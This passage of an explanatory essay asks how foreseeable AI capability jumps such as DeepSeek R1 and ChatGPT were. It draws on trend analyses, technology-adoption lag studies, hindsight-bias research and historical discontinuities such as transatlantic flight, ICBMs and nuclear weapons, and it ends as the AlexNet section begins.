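# How Visible AI Capability Jumps Were Before They Surprised People

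## What a capability jump is and what counts as an earlier sign

A capability jump is an advance in what AI systems can do that arrives much sooner, or is much larger, than recorded expectations or the past trend implied. Standard examples are AlphaGo's victory over the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016 and OpenAI's release of the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. People argue about these events largely because they want to know how much warning they will get of the next one. That depends on whether earlier papers, prototypes or narrow products show part of the capability, how long before the jump they appear, and whether anyone outside the laboratory can find them.

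The public and specialists can disagree about whether a sudden jump happened at all. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a "reasoning" model, meaning one that writes out intermediate steps before it answers. R1 drew enormous public attention, and the share price of the chipmaker Nvidia fell about 17%. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Dario Amodei argued that people had noticed the wrong model. R1 added a second stage of training to DeepSeek-V3, which had been out for about a month and was itself roughly on trend. By his estimate, the cost of training a model of given quality had been falling about fourfold a year, and V3 was enough weaker than the leading American models to halve the expected cost again. V3 could therefore have cost an eighth of what those models had cost a year earlier and still have been on trend. DeepSeek gave a figure of about $6 million; Anthropic,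 the company Amodei runs, had spent a few tens of millions on its comparable model.

Amodei had reasons to play down the release, since DeepSeek competes with his company and he was arguing for strict controls on chip exports to China. The fourfold rate was also partly his own guess. But both V3 and o1, the OpenAI reasoning model that he thought R1 essentially replicated, were public before R1 came out.

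### Three things "jump" can mean

A capability jump can mean a sudden rise in public attention or use, as happened with R1. It can also mean a break in a measured trend, where a score that had been climbing at a steady rate skips ahead or starts to climb faster. Or it can mean an outcome that forecasters rated unlikely in registered forecasts, which are dated predictions recorded before the outcome was known. Any of these can happen without the other two.

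Finding a break in a trend requires a metric with a long enough history. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) measures the size of a break by how many years earlier the progress came than the extrapolated trend predicted. The most careful search for breaks in recent AI progress is Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026). Epoch, a research group that tracks AI trends, fitted eight kinds of curve to each of four capability measures and checked how well each curve predicted the results of models released after the data used to fit it. On three of the measures, the best predictor was a pair of lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. The line for reasoning models had a one-off step up and then a slope two to three times steeper. On the fourth measure, a coding test that allows models only five attempts and no outside tools, a single straight line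 did best. That test had only about a year of data from before the reasoning models, so the analysis could easily have missed a break.

AI progress did speed up in 2024, at least in mathematics and programming, but it is harder to say exactly when. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates the change to April 2024 on the group's own index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, and to October 2024 on a measure of how long a task models can complete. A later Epoch AI analysis starts the new trend in September 2024, with the first reasoning models, and estimates its rate at 14 index points a year, compared with 6 for non-reasoning models. These dates differ by up to six months, which makes it hard to say how much warning there was.

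*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates that, despite the break, someone extrapolating capability scores in September 2024 would have only slightly underestimated the progress that followed. Nobody registered this forecast at the time; it is a reconstruction. Attention surged with R1, four months after the first reasoning models. By Amodei's account, R1 repeated what one of those models had already done.

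Some breaks may result from how people measure performance. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, note that language models improved sharply at adding large numbers once users prompted them to work step by step, while overall performance was rising smoothly. Researchers disagree about how unpredictable such leaps are, and *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) treats it as an open question whether the abilities appear suddenly or only seem to because of the measurement. Suppose a task has 20 steps and a model scores only if it gets all of them right. If errors are independent, a model that is 80% reliable on each step finishes about 1% of its attempts. At 90% it finishes 12%, and at 99% it finishes 82%. A chart of finished tasks would show a leap even though the model was already fairly reliable on single steps and kept improving. The leap still matters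 to a user who needs the whole task done, but someone tracking the single steps could have anticipated it.

Forecasts can fail badly even when a trend continues as before. The clearest example concerns cost rather than capability. In a late-2022 tournament, both machine-learning experts and superforecasters (people with an unusually good record at prediction) expected the most expensive training run of 2030 to cost around $100–180 million, according to *Language models surprised us*, a Planned Obsolescence blog post on how well experts had foreseen recent progress. By February 2026, Bengio and colleagues put the computing cost of leading runs at about $500 million. This required no break in the trend, since the computing power behind the largest models had already been growing about fivefold a year. The forecasters had in effect assumed that spending would slow sharply.

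Capability forecasts have also failed without attracting much public attention. In mid-2021, superforecasters predicted that the best model of June 2022 would solve about 13% of MATH, a set of high-school contest problems, and considered a score above 20% extremely unlikely. The best model solved 50%. Public excitement about language models came five months later, with ChatGPT. Even machine-learning experts surveyed in mid-2022 expected some milestones to take years, but ChatGPT and its successor GPT-4 reached them within months, according to Planned Obsolescence.

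ChatGPT is the best evidence that attention can surprise people who already know everything about the capability. It gained a million users in five days. Willison (2025), a software developer, marked its third birthday by collecting what OpenAI's staff had said about the launch. Greg Brockman, one of the company's founders, told *Forbes* that "none of us were that enamored by it". John Schulman, who worked on the model, had expected it to gain a following but not mainstream popularity. These people had used the model for months. What they misjudged was how many others would want it, and a count of users cannot by itself show that the underlying capability moved. (ChatGPT may have been a jump in the other senses as well. That needs separate evidence.)

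### Precursors, and how much each kind proves

A precursor is an earlier paper, prototype, contest result or narrow product that showed part of the later capability. It is a *public* precursor if an outsider could have found it at the time. Whether a precursor was public can change how we judge a case. For example, when the 50% result on MATH appeared, the best published score was about 7%. The paper reporting the 50% result also mentioned an unpublished result of about 20%, but a forecaster who had read everything in print beforehand would have known only about the 7%.

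Lead time is the time between a precursor becoming public and the event that surprised people. The lead time for R1 was about one month from V3 and about four months from the first version of o1.

Precursors also differ in how much they prove, and engineers have a scale for this. NASA devised technology readiness levels for space projects, and Martínez-Plumed, Caballero and colleagues (2022), in *AI Watch*, applied them to AI for the European Commission. Level 1 means that researchers have reported the basic principles. Level 9 means a finished system has worked under real operating conditions. Nine levels are too fine for historical cases, where the record is patchy, but they fold into four kinds of precursor without much violence:

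| Kind of precursor | Readiness levels (roughly) | What it shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theoretical argument | 1–2 | Someone has a reasoned case that the thing is possible | Whether anyone can build it |
| Paper with weak results | 3–4 | The method does something in the laboratory | Whether more work, data or computing power will make it good |
| Working prototype | 5–7 | A whole system runs in realistic conditions | Cost, and reliability outside the trial |
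| Narrow product in use | 8–9 | People use it for a real task | Whether it carries over to other tasks, and how many people want it |

The bottom row is a case of niche deployment, which is real use of a technology by a small group, or for a narrow task, before general use. It is the strongest kind of precursor and also the easiest to read too much into. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues found that AI systems reach high readiness for narrow abilities while more general versions of the same technology remain at low readiness. They give the example of a self-driving train, which can be ready for a subway but not for the general railway. A product that does one task well shows that the task is possible, but extending the technology to many tasks may take anywhere from a year to two decades.

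Theoretical arguments, in the top row, deserve more weight than their rank suggests. In 1939 Albert Einstein wrote to President Roosevelt that an atomic bomb was a realistic possibility. The letter doesn't count as a public precursor, because it was private and nobody had a device to show, but it came six years before the bomb. According to the Defense Science Board (2009), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, Roosevelt first responded by having the matter studied for $6,000 a year. Theoretical arguments tend to give the longest lead times, but they are also the easiest to set aside, because at that stage a sound argument looks much like an unsound one.

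### Four questions for each case

With these terms in place, the same questions can go to every event that people call a jump:

1. Which registered forecast or stated expectation did the event beat?
2. What were the first and the last public precursors, with dates?
3. What lead time did each give?
4. What did the precursors leave undetermined?

Beaten expectations vary a lot in quality. A forecast with a probability and a deadline is the most useful kind, and a survey of people in the field is also quite useful. A newspaper quotation is worth very little, because somebody has called almost everything impossible. On October 9, 1903, the *New York Times* published an article predicting that a working flying machine was one to ten million years away. According to the Defense Science Board, Orville Wright wrote in his diary the same day that he and his brother had started assembly. They flew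 that December. The article is evidence of what one writer believed, but not of what people who followed gliding experiments expected.

The second question covers both the earliest and the latest precursors because either one alone misleads. The earliest precursors usually appear long before the event but prove little, and by the time stronger evidence appears, there is usually hardly any time left to act. Any event can look as if it was foreseeable for a decade if a writer reports only the earliest paper, or as if it came without warning if the writer reports only the last prototype.

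Judged by these questions, R1 was a jump in public attention and probably not in capability. The nearest thing to a beaten expectation is Nvidia's share price, which depends on expected chip sales and only indirectly on what models can do. The obvious public precursors are o1 and V3. If Amodei is right, most of R1's technical side could be predicted from them, because o1 had already shown the reasoning and V3 the expected fall in cost. He thought the new development was that a Chinese company had delivered that fall first, but V3 had shown that too. Neither model showed that the public would care. He suspected that R1 drew attention partly because it let users read its chain of reasoning, while o1 had shown only the final answer.

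### The hindsight problem

There is a trap in all of this. Once the outcome is known, a search for precursors will nearly always find one.

The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff (2003), in *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, a reprint of his 1975 paper, measured how much knowing an outcome changes the way people judge the evidence that came before it. He gave people a short account of an unfamiliar event, such as the war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814, and four possible endings. Some people got only the account, while others were also told which ending had occurred. For most of the groups told an ending, it was false. Everyone then estimated how likely each ending had been. In all 24 comparisons, people who were told an ending rated it as more likely than people who got only the account did, by 10.8 percentage points on average. False endings had this effect too, so an account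 can seem to contain signs of something that never happened.

Being told the outcome also changed which facts seemed to matter. One sentence in the account said that British officers learned caution only after sharp reverses. Readers told of a British victory rated its relevance at 5.78 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.11 for readers told of a Gurkha victory. People looking for precursors to a capability jump do the same thing when they judge the relevance of earlier papers already knowing the outcome. Trying to be careful does not help much either. In a follow-up experiment, Fischhoff asked people to answer as if they had not known the outcome, and they still overestimated what they would have known. He allowed that some of the shift could be legitimate learning, because an outcome does reveal something about the facts that preceded it, but he doubted that this explained all of it.

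The Defense Science Board faced the same difficulty from the other direction, starting with surprises and working back to the warnings. It reviewed surprises to the United States from Pearl Harbor onward and concluded that nearly every one "had been foreseen by someone, somewhere". It also found that the correct warnings had usually been lost among hundreds of others that looked about as valid. Suppose ten surprises each had one correct warning on file, among a thousand that looked about as valid. Any given warning would then have had about a 1% chance of being right, even though every surprise had been foreseen.

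A list of precursors to famous AI successes shows only how often a jump had an earlier sign. To judge how informative such a sign was at the time, researchers have to start from all the demonstrations that looked equally promising and count the false alarms, meaning those that were not followed by the expected jump or adoption within a stated time. They have to set that time in advance, because without a deadline they could always describe a failed precursor as an early one.

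## How long past technologies existed before they spread

Most technologies that people now use every day spent years, and often decades, as patents, prototypes or slow-selling products before they spread. A technology's invention-to-adoption lag is the time from its first working form to its wide use. Long lags would help anyone who wants warning of a capability jump, because new technologies would usually be visible for a long time before they spread. Marketing researchers and economists have measured lags for dozens of products, from the sewing machine to 4G. Their averages range from six years to more than fifty, mostly because they use different events to mark the start and end of the lag.

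### What the lag studies found

The longest average covers the whole path from initial concept to mass-market sale. *Innovations' Origins* (Golder, Shacham and Mitra, 2009) traced 29 radical innovations along this path and found that it took at least 50 years on average. The paper divided the time into conceptualization, gestation, early incubation and late incubation. A stage tended to last longer when the firm leading the work changed between its start and end, which happened often. Of the firms that were first to commercialize an innovation, 76% failed to launch it in the broader market, so someone who spotted the first company to sell a new kind of product would usually have been wrong to expect that company to bring it to the mass market.

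Agarwal and Bayus studied 30 consumer and industrial products that went on sale in the United States over about 150 years in *The Market Evolution and Sales Takeoff of Product Innovations* (2002). The products took about 30 years on average to get from invention to commercialization, and 14 more before sales took off, according to *Measuring the duration of formative phases for energy technologies* (Bento and Wilson, 2016). The time from commercialization to takeoff varied widely. Based on the dates for 30 new markets in *Creating Growth in New Markets* (Bayus, Kang and Agarwal, 2007), the period of low sales lasted 2 years for the compact disc player and 37 for the electric blanket.

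Agarwal and Bayus think early sales stay low because the first versions of a product are primitive. Demand then picks up as more firms enter the market, quality improves, and prices possibly fall. In their analysis, the entry of new firms explained the timing of takeoff better than any other factor, including price. The personal computer fits this well. As many as 93 firms were competing before sales took off in 1982, when they rose 291% that year. Outsiders can count firms, so in this case at least, the takeoff had a visible sign.

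Gross, Hanna and colleagues, in *How long does innovation and commercialisation in the energy sectors take?* (2018), measured how long 13 energy and consumer technologies took to get from the first laboratory test of a prototype to 20% of their eventual peak use. The median was 32 years, with a range from 20 for the LCD television to 69 for the car. Ways of generating electricity took longer (a median of 43 years) than products for consumers and other energy users (27 years). The median time from prototype to market was 18 years, as was the median time from market to 20% of peak use.

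The lag is much shorter when measured only from the finished product. *Extent and Impact of Incubation Time in New Product Diffusion* (Kohli, Lehmann and Pae, 1999) defines incubation time as the time between a finished product and its first substantial sales, and measures it from the last patent filed before launch. For 32 consumer durables, the mean was 8.3 years and the median was 7. The electric knife had no incubation time, while the dishwasher, which an American invented in 1889, had 23 years.

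Kohli and colleagues suggest several reasons why a finished product might not spread right away. The maker may lack money or distribution, the price may be too high, or the product may need something else that does not exist yet. The dishwasher needed special soap and a better rack, and ideas about cleanliness and about who in the family did the dishes also held it back. Most consumer electronics that relied on new software or a network of users took more than ten years to spread. But the room air conditioner needed few supporting products and still took 22 years, and the researchers admit that their list does not amount to a general law.

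### Why the averages differ

| Study | Clock starts | Clock stops | Typical lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Golder and colleagues | Initial concept | Mass-market launch | At least 50 years (mean) |
| Agarwal and Bayus | Invention | Sales takeoff | About 44 years (mean) |
| Gross and colleagues | First laboratory prototype | 20% of peak use | 32 years (median) |
| Kohli and colleagues | Last patent before launch | First substantial sales | 8.3 years (mean) |

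Counting from a later point, a product's introduction, gives an even shorter time. *Will It Ever Fly?* (Golder and Tellis, 1997) found a mean of six years from introduction to sales takeoff for recent product categories.

The samples differ too, but the choice of start and end dates can change the answer severalfold for a single product. According to Bayus and colleagues, people conceived of the personal computer in the 1950s, it became technically possible in the 1960s, and the first commercial models appeared in 1974. Its takeoff in 1982 came 23 to 32 years after the concept but only 8 years after the first commercial model. Kohli and colleagues date the invention to 1962 and the launch to 1975, a gap of 13 years.

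The end dates are also less certain than they look. Kohli and colleagues set the launch at the first year with substantial sales data, and they warn that both their start and end dates contain errors. They give the vacuum cleaner an incubation time of one year, from 1907 to 1908, but Bayus and colleagues report that its sales stayed low until 1933. The dishwasher's 23-year incubation ends in 1912, but its sales did not take off until the mid-1940s. Some of these incubation times therefore end at niche deployment.

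Starting points can vary even more. Gross and colleagues begin the history of solar power with the silicon cell that Bell Laboratories made in 1954. Physicists had observed the photovoltaic effect in selenium in the late 1870s, and starting there would add about 75 years. Those extra years would be a poor measure of warning, because nobody could tell from the selenium effect when solar panels would be worth buying. The prototype is probably the fairest starting point for judging how much notice an outsider could have had, and wide use typically came about three decades after it.

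### Whether lags are getting shorter

One kind of lag has since fallen sharply, and in that respect the historical examples above, many of them kitchen appliances, matter less. *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?* (Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, 2026), a working paper from the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), a United Nations agency, covers 31 technologies in 139 countries over two centuries. It defines adoption lag as the time from a technology's invention anywhere to its first use in a given country. Fink, Menéndez and Raffo estimated this lag from the shape of each country's usage curve and kept only the 57% of estimates that were plausible and precise. The average lag fell from 50 years before 1950 to 15 years after 2000.

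The 15-year figure is hard to reconcile with the paper's own table, in which the only two technologies invented after 2000, 3G and 4G, have average lags of 7 and 2 years. Either figure still shows a steep drop. The telegraph took an average of 51 years to reach a country, and the cellphone took 14. WIPO's *How do new technologies diffuse?*, a chapter built on the same data, describes ChatGPT as an extreme case of the trend, with users in virtually every country within days of its release. WIPO attributes this speed to the internet already being in place. Electric cars have spread more slowly than other recent inventions because they need charging stations and grid capacity, which take years to build.

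None of this shows that the earlier stage, from invention to product, has become any shorter. The trouble is again where the clock starts. For 2G, 3G and 4G, Fink and colleagues took the date of invention to be the commercial launch: Finland in 1991, Japan in 2001 and Norway in 2009. For electric cars they used a General Motors prototype from 1973, and for solar power the Bell Laboratories cell of 1954. The average lags for those two are 37 and 56 years. Phones look fast partly because the years of laboratory work fall outside the measurement. The same goes for ChatGPT, whose "days" run from its public release. (It is not in the underlying estimates at all, because WIPO does not yet have the long-run data.)

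The data also exaggerate the latest part of the fall in lags, because they leave out countries that haven't yet adopted the newer technologies. 4G arrived in 2009 and the data on it end in 2023, so the longest lag they could show is 14 years, even if some countries were going to take 40. This can't explain the whole fall, since cellphones and personal computers date from the 1970s, early enough for long lags to appear in the data.

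There is little direct evidence on the stage before launch, and most of it suggests that its length has not changed much. Kohli and colleagues found essentially no relationship between incubation time and year of launch (a correlation of 0.02). The video recorder, the compact disc player, the personal computer and the cellphone, all launched between 1975 and 1983, had incubation times of 13 to 17 years, well above the sample average. WIPO's *World Intellectual Property Report 2026* (2026) reprints International Energy Agency figures for the time from prototype to market and the time from then until the technology reached 1% of its market. LED lights took 10 years for each stage. Wind power took 21 years and then 10, and the lithium-ion car battery took 29 and then 6. In all six cases listed, getting from prototype to market took at least as long as then reaching 1% of the market.

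Some evidence suggests that technologies now develop faster. WIPO also reports that the time before a patent receives its first citation from abroad has halved over 50 years, so inventors seem to learn of each other's work sooner, which could speed up development. But this measure counts only citations that arrive within five years, and it still takes 10 years on average for a scientific article to be cited in a patent. Gross and colleagues had the impression that newer products had developed faster, but they thought 13 technologies were too few to confirm it. Their method also tends to underestimate the lags of products whose use is still growing, because it treats current use as the peak.

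There is stronger evidence that the stage after launch has become shorter. In data from Bayus and colleagues, products first sold before 1946 took an average of 19 years to reach takeoff, while later ones took 9. The sample may make recent products look faster than they were, for the same reason as with 4G, but the direction of the change agrees with WIPO's data.

If this is right, most people have lost the warning they rely on, which is the time between a technology's launch and its wide use. The dishwasher took about three decades to catch on after it went on sale, while ChatGPT took days. For technologies like ChatGPT, any warning has to come from the papers and prototypes that precede the launch.

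### How often an observer would have to look

Suppose that every *T* years an observer surveys all products that exist but are not yet on sale. If inventions arrive at random moments between surveys, a product that exists for *L* years before it goes on sale has a chance of *L*/*T* of appearing in at least one survey, or 1 if *L* is longer than *T*.

Kohli and colleagues date the electric can opener's last patent to 1955 and its launch to 1957, so the gap between them, *L*, is two years. A survey every five years would have had a 40% chance of finding it before launch, and a survey every ten years a 20% chance. Both surveys would have found the dishwasher, which had a gap of 23 years, but not the electric knife. Across all 32 products, the average chance is 84% for the five-yearly survey and 66% for the ten-yearly one.

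That is a surprisingly good result for a survey done only once every five years, but it somewhat overstates the survey's usefulness because it counts products spotted just a week before launch, which is too late to be much use. If the observer needs at least two years of notice, the formula uses *L* – 2 in place of *L*, and the result for the five-yearly survey drops to 68%.

If technology moved twelve times faster, each lag in the list would be the same number of months instead of years. A survey every five years would then catch only 14% of the products. The observer would have to survey every five months to catch 84% again.

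| Lags measured in | Survey every | Caught before launch | Caught with at least two years (or months) left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years | 5 years | 84% | 68% |
| Years | 10 years | 66% | 54% |
| Months | 3 months | 92% | 77% |
| Months | 6 months | 79% | 65% |
| Months | 12 months | 60% | 48% |

The bottom half of the table is an illustration, since nobody measured those products in months. But lags of that length do occur in AI. DeepSeek's R1 came about one month after V3 and about four months after the first version of o1. Before R1 appeared, a quarterly survey would have been certain to include o1 and would have had a one-in-three chance of including V3. For an annual report, the chances would have been one in three for o1 and about one in twelve for V3.

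The real catch rates would have been lower, because the calculation assumes that the observer recognizes every product on sight and that every product is visible from the day of its last patent filing, and neither assumption is quite true. American patent applications in that period stayed secret until the patent office granted them, so the public part of each lag was shorter than the lag measured from filing.

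Products with shorter incubation times also tended to reach peak sales sooner after launch. The correlation between the two times was 0.68 across the sample. The electric knife reached its peak in 2 years, and the trash compactor, after one year of incubation, reached its peak in 3. The dishwasher took 49 years. The vacuum cleaner was an exception, with one year of incubation and 21 years from launch to peak. The products that a survey is most likely to miss therefore also leave the least time to react after launch.

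### Why these studies cannot say which precursors will succeed

Every technology in these samples succeeded. Kohli and colleagues studied only successful products because data on failures are harder to get, and because managers who launch a product assume it will do well. Gross and colleagues left out "failed" technologies, partly because they lacked good data. All 30 products that Agarwal and Bayus studied led to successful new markets, according to MIT Sloan Management Review's *What Causes Markets To Take Off?* Golder and colleagues followed innovations through to the mass market, and Fink and colleagues chose major technologies that both rich and poor countries had widely adopted.

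These samples are therefore limited in the same way as a list of precursors to famous AI successes, because they contain no false alarms. Even the finding that successful products had precursors is partly a result of the method, since Kohli and colleagues measure each wait from a patent and so exclude any product without one. They also use the last patent before launch, which nobody can identify until the launch has happened. The inventor of the zipper received a first patent in 1893, the modern version was patented in 1913, and sales took off in the 1930s. An observer in 1893 who expected a wait of about eight years would have predicted the takeoff decades too early.

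The survey calculation also leaves out products that never sold. A survey every five years would have caught about 27 of the 32 products. If it had also listed 27 products that never sold, a listed product would have had a 50% chance of success. With 270 such products, the chance would have been 9%. The lag data fit both cases equally well.

Failures would also accumulate on the list, because a product that never sells appears in every later survey, while one that incubates for a year drops off after that year. Slow products are overrepresented even when all of them eventually succeed. If an observer had looked at a random moment and found some of the 32 products still incubating, the full incubation times of those products would have averaged about 12 years, compared with 8.3 for the whole sample. The observer would have concluded from these products that new products take longer to arrive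 than they really do.

Bento and Wilson measured the formative phase of 16 energy technologies, the early period in which a technology becomes established in the market, and found that it lasted 22 years on average. They say their work cannot be used to make forecasts about new inventions, because some of their measures apply only to a completed life cycle. A definition such as "20% of peak use" has the same limitation, since it requires knowing the peak.

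The chemical company DuPont published an analysis that started from early projects. In 1968, its research and development managers said which of these projects the company should abandon and which they thought could yield a sudden breakthrough. *Unleash the Unexpected for Radical Innovation*, in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, calls the analysis one of the starkest illustrations of how unpredictable breakthroughs are. As professional research managers, they presumably knew a good deal more about the projects than an outsider reading patents would have.

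## Sudden jumps in older technologies and in image recognition

The time between a technology's invention and its adoption doesn't show how steadily it improved in between. People who try to foresee a capability jump usually plot past records, extend the line and expect the next result to fall near it. AI Impacts spent about five years collecting cases in which the next result was far above the line. Its collection gives a rough idea of how rare these cases are. For some of them, we can also check whether an observer could have foreseen the jump by watching something other than past records.

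### How AI Impacts measures a jump

AI Impacts gives the example of a record that stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by two units a year. A new development then takes it to 800. The extra 200 units would have taken 100 years at the old rate. Five of those years have already passed, so AI Impacts counts this as a 95-year discontinuity. It calls a discontinuity moderate if it is between 10 and 100 years and large if it is at least 100.

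The measured size of a jump depends on the earlier rate of progress, which researchers have to estimate. According to AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, the researchers nearly always assumed a straight line or an exponential curve and used their own judgement about which fitted better. That choice can greatly change the result. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, describes the SS Great Eastern, a steamship that seems to have weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. Compared with an exponential trend in the size of British warships, it came about 400 years early. But warships had been growing faster than exponentially, and compared with a curve that allows for this, the ship was only 11 to 13 years early.

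Thin data can also produce misleading results. Columbus's second voyage counts as a 1,465-year advance in the speed of crossing the Atlantic under this method, mostly because his first voyage was slow. A researcher therefore judged whether each jump was a clear departure from a well-established trend. Columbus's voyage was not, so it isn't among the jumps that AI Impacts calls "robust".

The group examined 38 trends and found 63 events that produced a discontinuity of at least ten years. Ten of these events were both large and robust, and 12 of the 38 trends (32%) contained at least one of them.

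That 32% is only a rough upper bound on how often technological trends jump, because AI Impacts went looking for jumps. It collected about ninety suggestions of technologies that might have progressed abruptly, partly by offering a bounty and searching Google Images for abrupt graphs, and then favoured measures that looked likely to contain a discontinuity. A random sample of trends would presumably contain fewer. The bound is rough because the group studied some trends over short periods and may have missed jumps outside them. On average, each trend had about 0.001 large robust discontinuities a year. Someone watching a hundred trends like these would therefore see one about every ten years, and would probably wait longer if the trends were ordinary ones.

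### Fast trends that reached a threshold

Four of the ten large robust events involved getting something across the Atlantic, where getting halfway is worth very little. In June 1919, John Alcock and Arthur Brown made the first non-stop flight across, in a modified bomber that averaged 106 knots. The fastest ocean liner had averaged about 26. Liners had been gaining a little over a fifth of a knot a year, so the extra 80 knots equaled about 360 years of progress at that rate. Subtracting the decade or so since the last liner record gives the 351 years AI Impacts reports.

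Planes had become fast gradually, though. As Grace points out, the Wright brothers' aircraft of 1903 had a top speed of about 30 miles an hour, which the best liner averaged in 1909. If the plane could have crossed the ocean, it would have been about six years ahead of the liners, too little to count as a discontinuity. But the first planes flew only hundreds of feet, and the crossing was about 1,600 miles. Planes became faster for 16 years without affecting the Atlantic record. When they could finally fly far enough, the record rose in a single day to reflect all of that extra speed.

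In the threshold mechanism, a technology improves gradually but doesn't count on some measure until it meets a minimum requirement, and by then it may be far ahead of the previous record. Anyone who follows the new technology's own progress can see the jump coming. In AI Impacts' data on aircraft speed from 1903 to 1976, the only jump equal to more than ten years of progress at the previous rate came in 1956. So a person who followed aviation before 1919 could have worked out roughly how fast a plane would cross the Atlantic. The date was harder to predict, because it depended on range and was delayed by the First World War. Even so, the *Daily Mail* had publicly offered a large cash prize for the crossing, and several teams were preparing to attempt it when Alcock and Brown succeeded.

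The intercontinental ballistic missile is an even clearer case, because physics set a minimum size for the jump. The Soviet Union first tested one successfully in August 1957, and its average speed was probably around 10,000 knots. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in long-range military payload delivery* lists the previous record for carrying a weapon across the Atlantic as 288 knots, set by a 1945 airliner. That makes the missile a discontinuity of about 500 years.

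People could not have seen a slow transatlantic missile first, because a ballistic missile needs a high launch speed to go that far. It coasts for most of its flight, like a thrown stone. If we ignore air resistance and the curvature of the Earth, its greatest range is *v*²/*g*, where *v* is its launch speed and *g* is the acceleration due to gravity, so a missile with half the speed goes only a quarter as far. Grace calculates that crossing the Atlantic at its narrowest requires about 7,000 knots. The jump would have been smaller than 100 years only if the missile had travelled at less than 2,314 knots, and at that speed it would have fallen into the sea within 300 kilometres.

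But slower missiles with shorter ranges already existed. AI Impacts' altitude records include Germany's V-2 rocket, which reached about 175 kilometres in 1944. Under the same simplifying assumptions, a rocket can travel twice as far along the ground as it can climb, so the V-2 had a potential range of about 350 kilometres. The Atlantic is about seven times as wide, but because range grows with the square of speed, a rocket would need only about 2.7 times the V-2's speed to cross it. Germany was already firing V-2s at cities, so their existence was public knowledge 13 years before the Soviet test.

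Grace argues that an observer could plausibly have forecast the jump by noticing that rockets were gaining speed faster than planes. She made this argument in 2020, knowing the outcome, and Fischhoff's experiments on hindsight are a reason to discount it somewhat. But the formula for a projectile's range was centuries old by 1944, so an observer could have calculated how big the jump would be if someone built a fast enough rocket, even without knowing whether or when that would happen.

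### Jumps that followed a discovery

The jumps in superconductors came with much less warning. Superconductors carry electricity without resistance below a certain temperature. Between 1911 and 1986, the highest such temperature rose gradually from about 4 kelvin (degrees above absolute zero) to less than 30, and the standard theory seemed to rule out going much higher. In 1986, researchers found a ceramic that worked at 35 kelvin, and in 1987 a related ceramic reached 93. According to AI Impacts' *Historic trends in the maximum superconducting temperature*, the 1986 result was a 26-year discontinuity and the 1987 result a 140-year one.

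A forecaster who extended the trend in 1986 would have expected the record temperature for superconductivity to be about 35.4 kelvin the next year. Physicists had reason to expect more, because a ceramic had just broken a supposed limit. Earlier record holders had been metals and alloys, so there was a whole family of similar materials left to try. Physicists therefore had about a year's notice that a large jump might be coming. They couldn't tell from the 1986 discovery how high the record would go, and it kept climbing, passing 130 kelvin by 1993.

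Sudden jumps may often coincide with changes in the rate of progress. Grace counted 15 trends in which the rate of progress changed sharply, and in 14 of them at least one of these changes coincided with a discontinuity. She calls this a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds up, a modest jump is an early sign of faster progress, which often follows it.

Unlike planes and rockets, nuclear weapons had no weaker versions already in use whose progress an outsider could follow. Over about a thousand years, chemical explosives had gone from roughly half the power of TNT, weight for weight, to twice its power. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* estimates that this jump equaled about 7,000 years of progress at the earlier rate. A threshold was involved here too, since a nuclear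 chain reaction needs a critical mass of material.

People could see the science that led to nuclear weapons. A few years before the bomb, not even physicists generally thought such weapons were possible, according to AI Impacts' *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?* Most came to consider them plausible from about 1939, after the discovery of nuclear fission, and newspapers and radio covered the idea that year. The United States then spent a sum equal to roughly 1% of its 1943 economic output on building them. AI Impacts' *What’s up with nuclear weapons?* suggests that the money may have arrived so suddenly because people already foresaw a huge jump, in which case their foresight helped to cause it.

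The public precursor came about six years before the bomb, and secrecy hid most of what followed. At least one person took the secrecy itself as a clue. In 1942, the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov, then a lieutenant in the Red Army, saw that articles on nuclear topics had disappeared from recent foreign journals. He concluded that Western scientists were working on a bomb and wrote to Stalin, according to *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров*, an anniversary article from Scientific Russia. Flerov had discovered spontaneous fission in uranium, so he knew what the journals should have contained. Few other readers would have noticed the missing articles, and outsiders trying to follow unpublished work in AI laboratories now face a similar problem.

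### A jump on one measure can be steady progress on another

In 1858, the first transatlantic telegraph cable increased the speed of sending a short message by more than 2,000 years' worth of progress at the previous rate. But it took 16 hours to transmit 98 words. A ship took over a week but could carry any number of words, so it was still faster for messages longer than about 1,400 words. Someone tracking the time to send a long report across the ocean would have seen no progress from the cable.

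The Atlantic flight was similar, with a jump of 351 years in crossing speed but nothing remarkable in aircraft speed. Nuclear weapons may be another example. They greatly increased explosive power per kilogram, but AI Impacts found no clear advance in explosive power per dollar, although its cost data are weak. The group suggests that progress may be steadier on the measures people care about most, because people search hard for improvements and many small ones are available. Its wider data partly fit this. Features of products, such as the size of a ship, had an average of 4.6 discontinuities per trend, compared with 0.7 for all other measures.

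If this is right, forecasters can avoid some surprises by looking for the measure that changes smoothly. But almost any event will look smooth on some measure chosen afterwards, and the smooth measure may not be the one that matters. A general who had tracked the cost of explosives until 1945 might have seen no break in the trend, but he would still have been astonished that one plane could destroy a city.

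Even the right measure helps only if the forecaster knows what level matters. *Can we use past progress to extrapolate when we'll build smarter-than-human AI?*, a page on the website If Anyone Builds It, objects to AI forecasts on the grounds that people can often predict how high a line on a graph will be in a year or two, but rarely know which height will correspond to an important change in the real world. For transatlantic flight in 1919, people did know the level that mattered, because they knew the width of the Atlantic.

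### AlexNet

AlexNet, a neural network that won the ImageNet contest in 2012, is the usual example of a sudden jump in image recognition. The contest began in 2010. Programs were trained on about 1.2 million labelled images, then tested on photographs of 1,000 kinds of object. A program could make five guesses for each photograph, and it made an error if none was right. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) gives the results for the first five years, except for the second-best score of 2014, which comes from the textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026).

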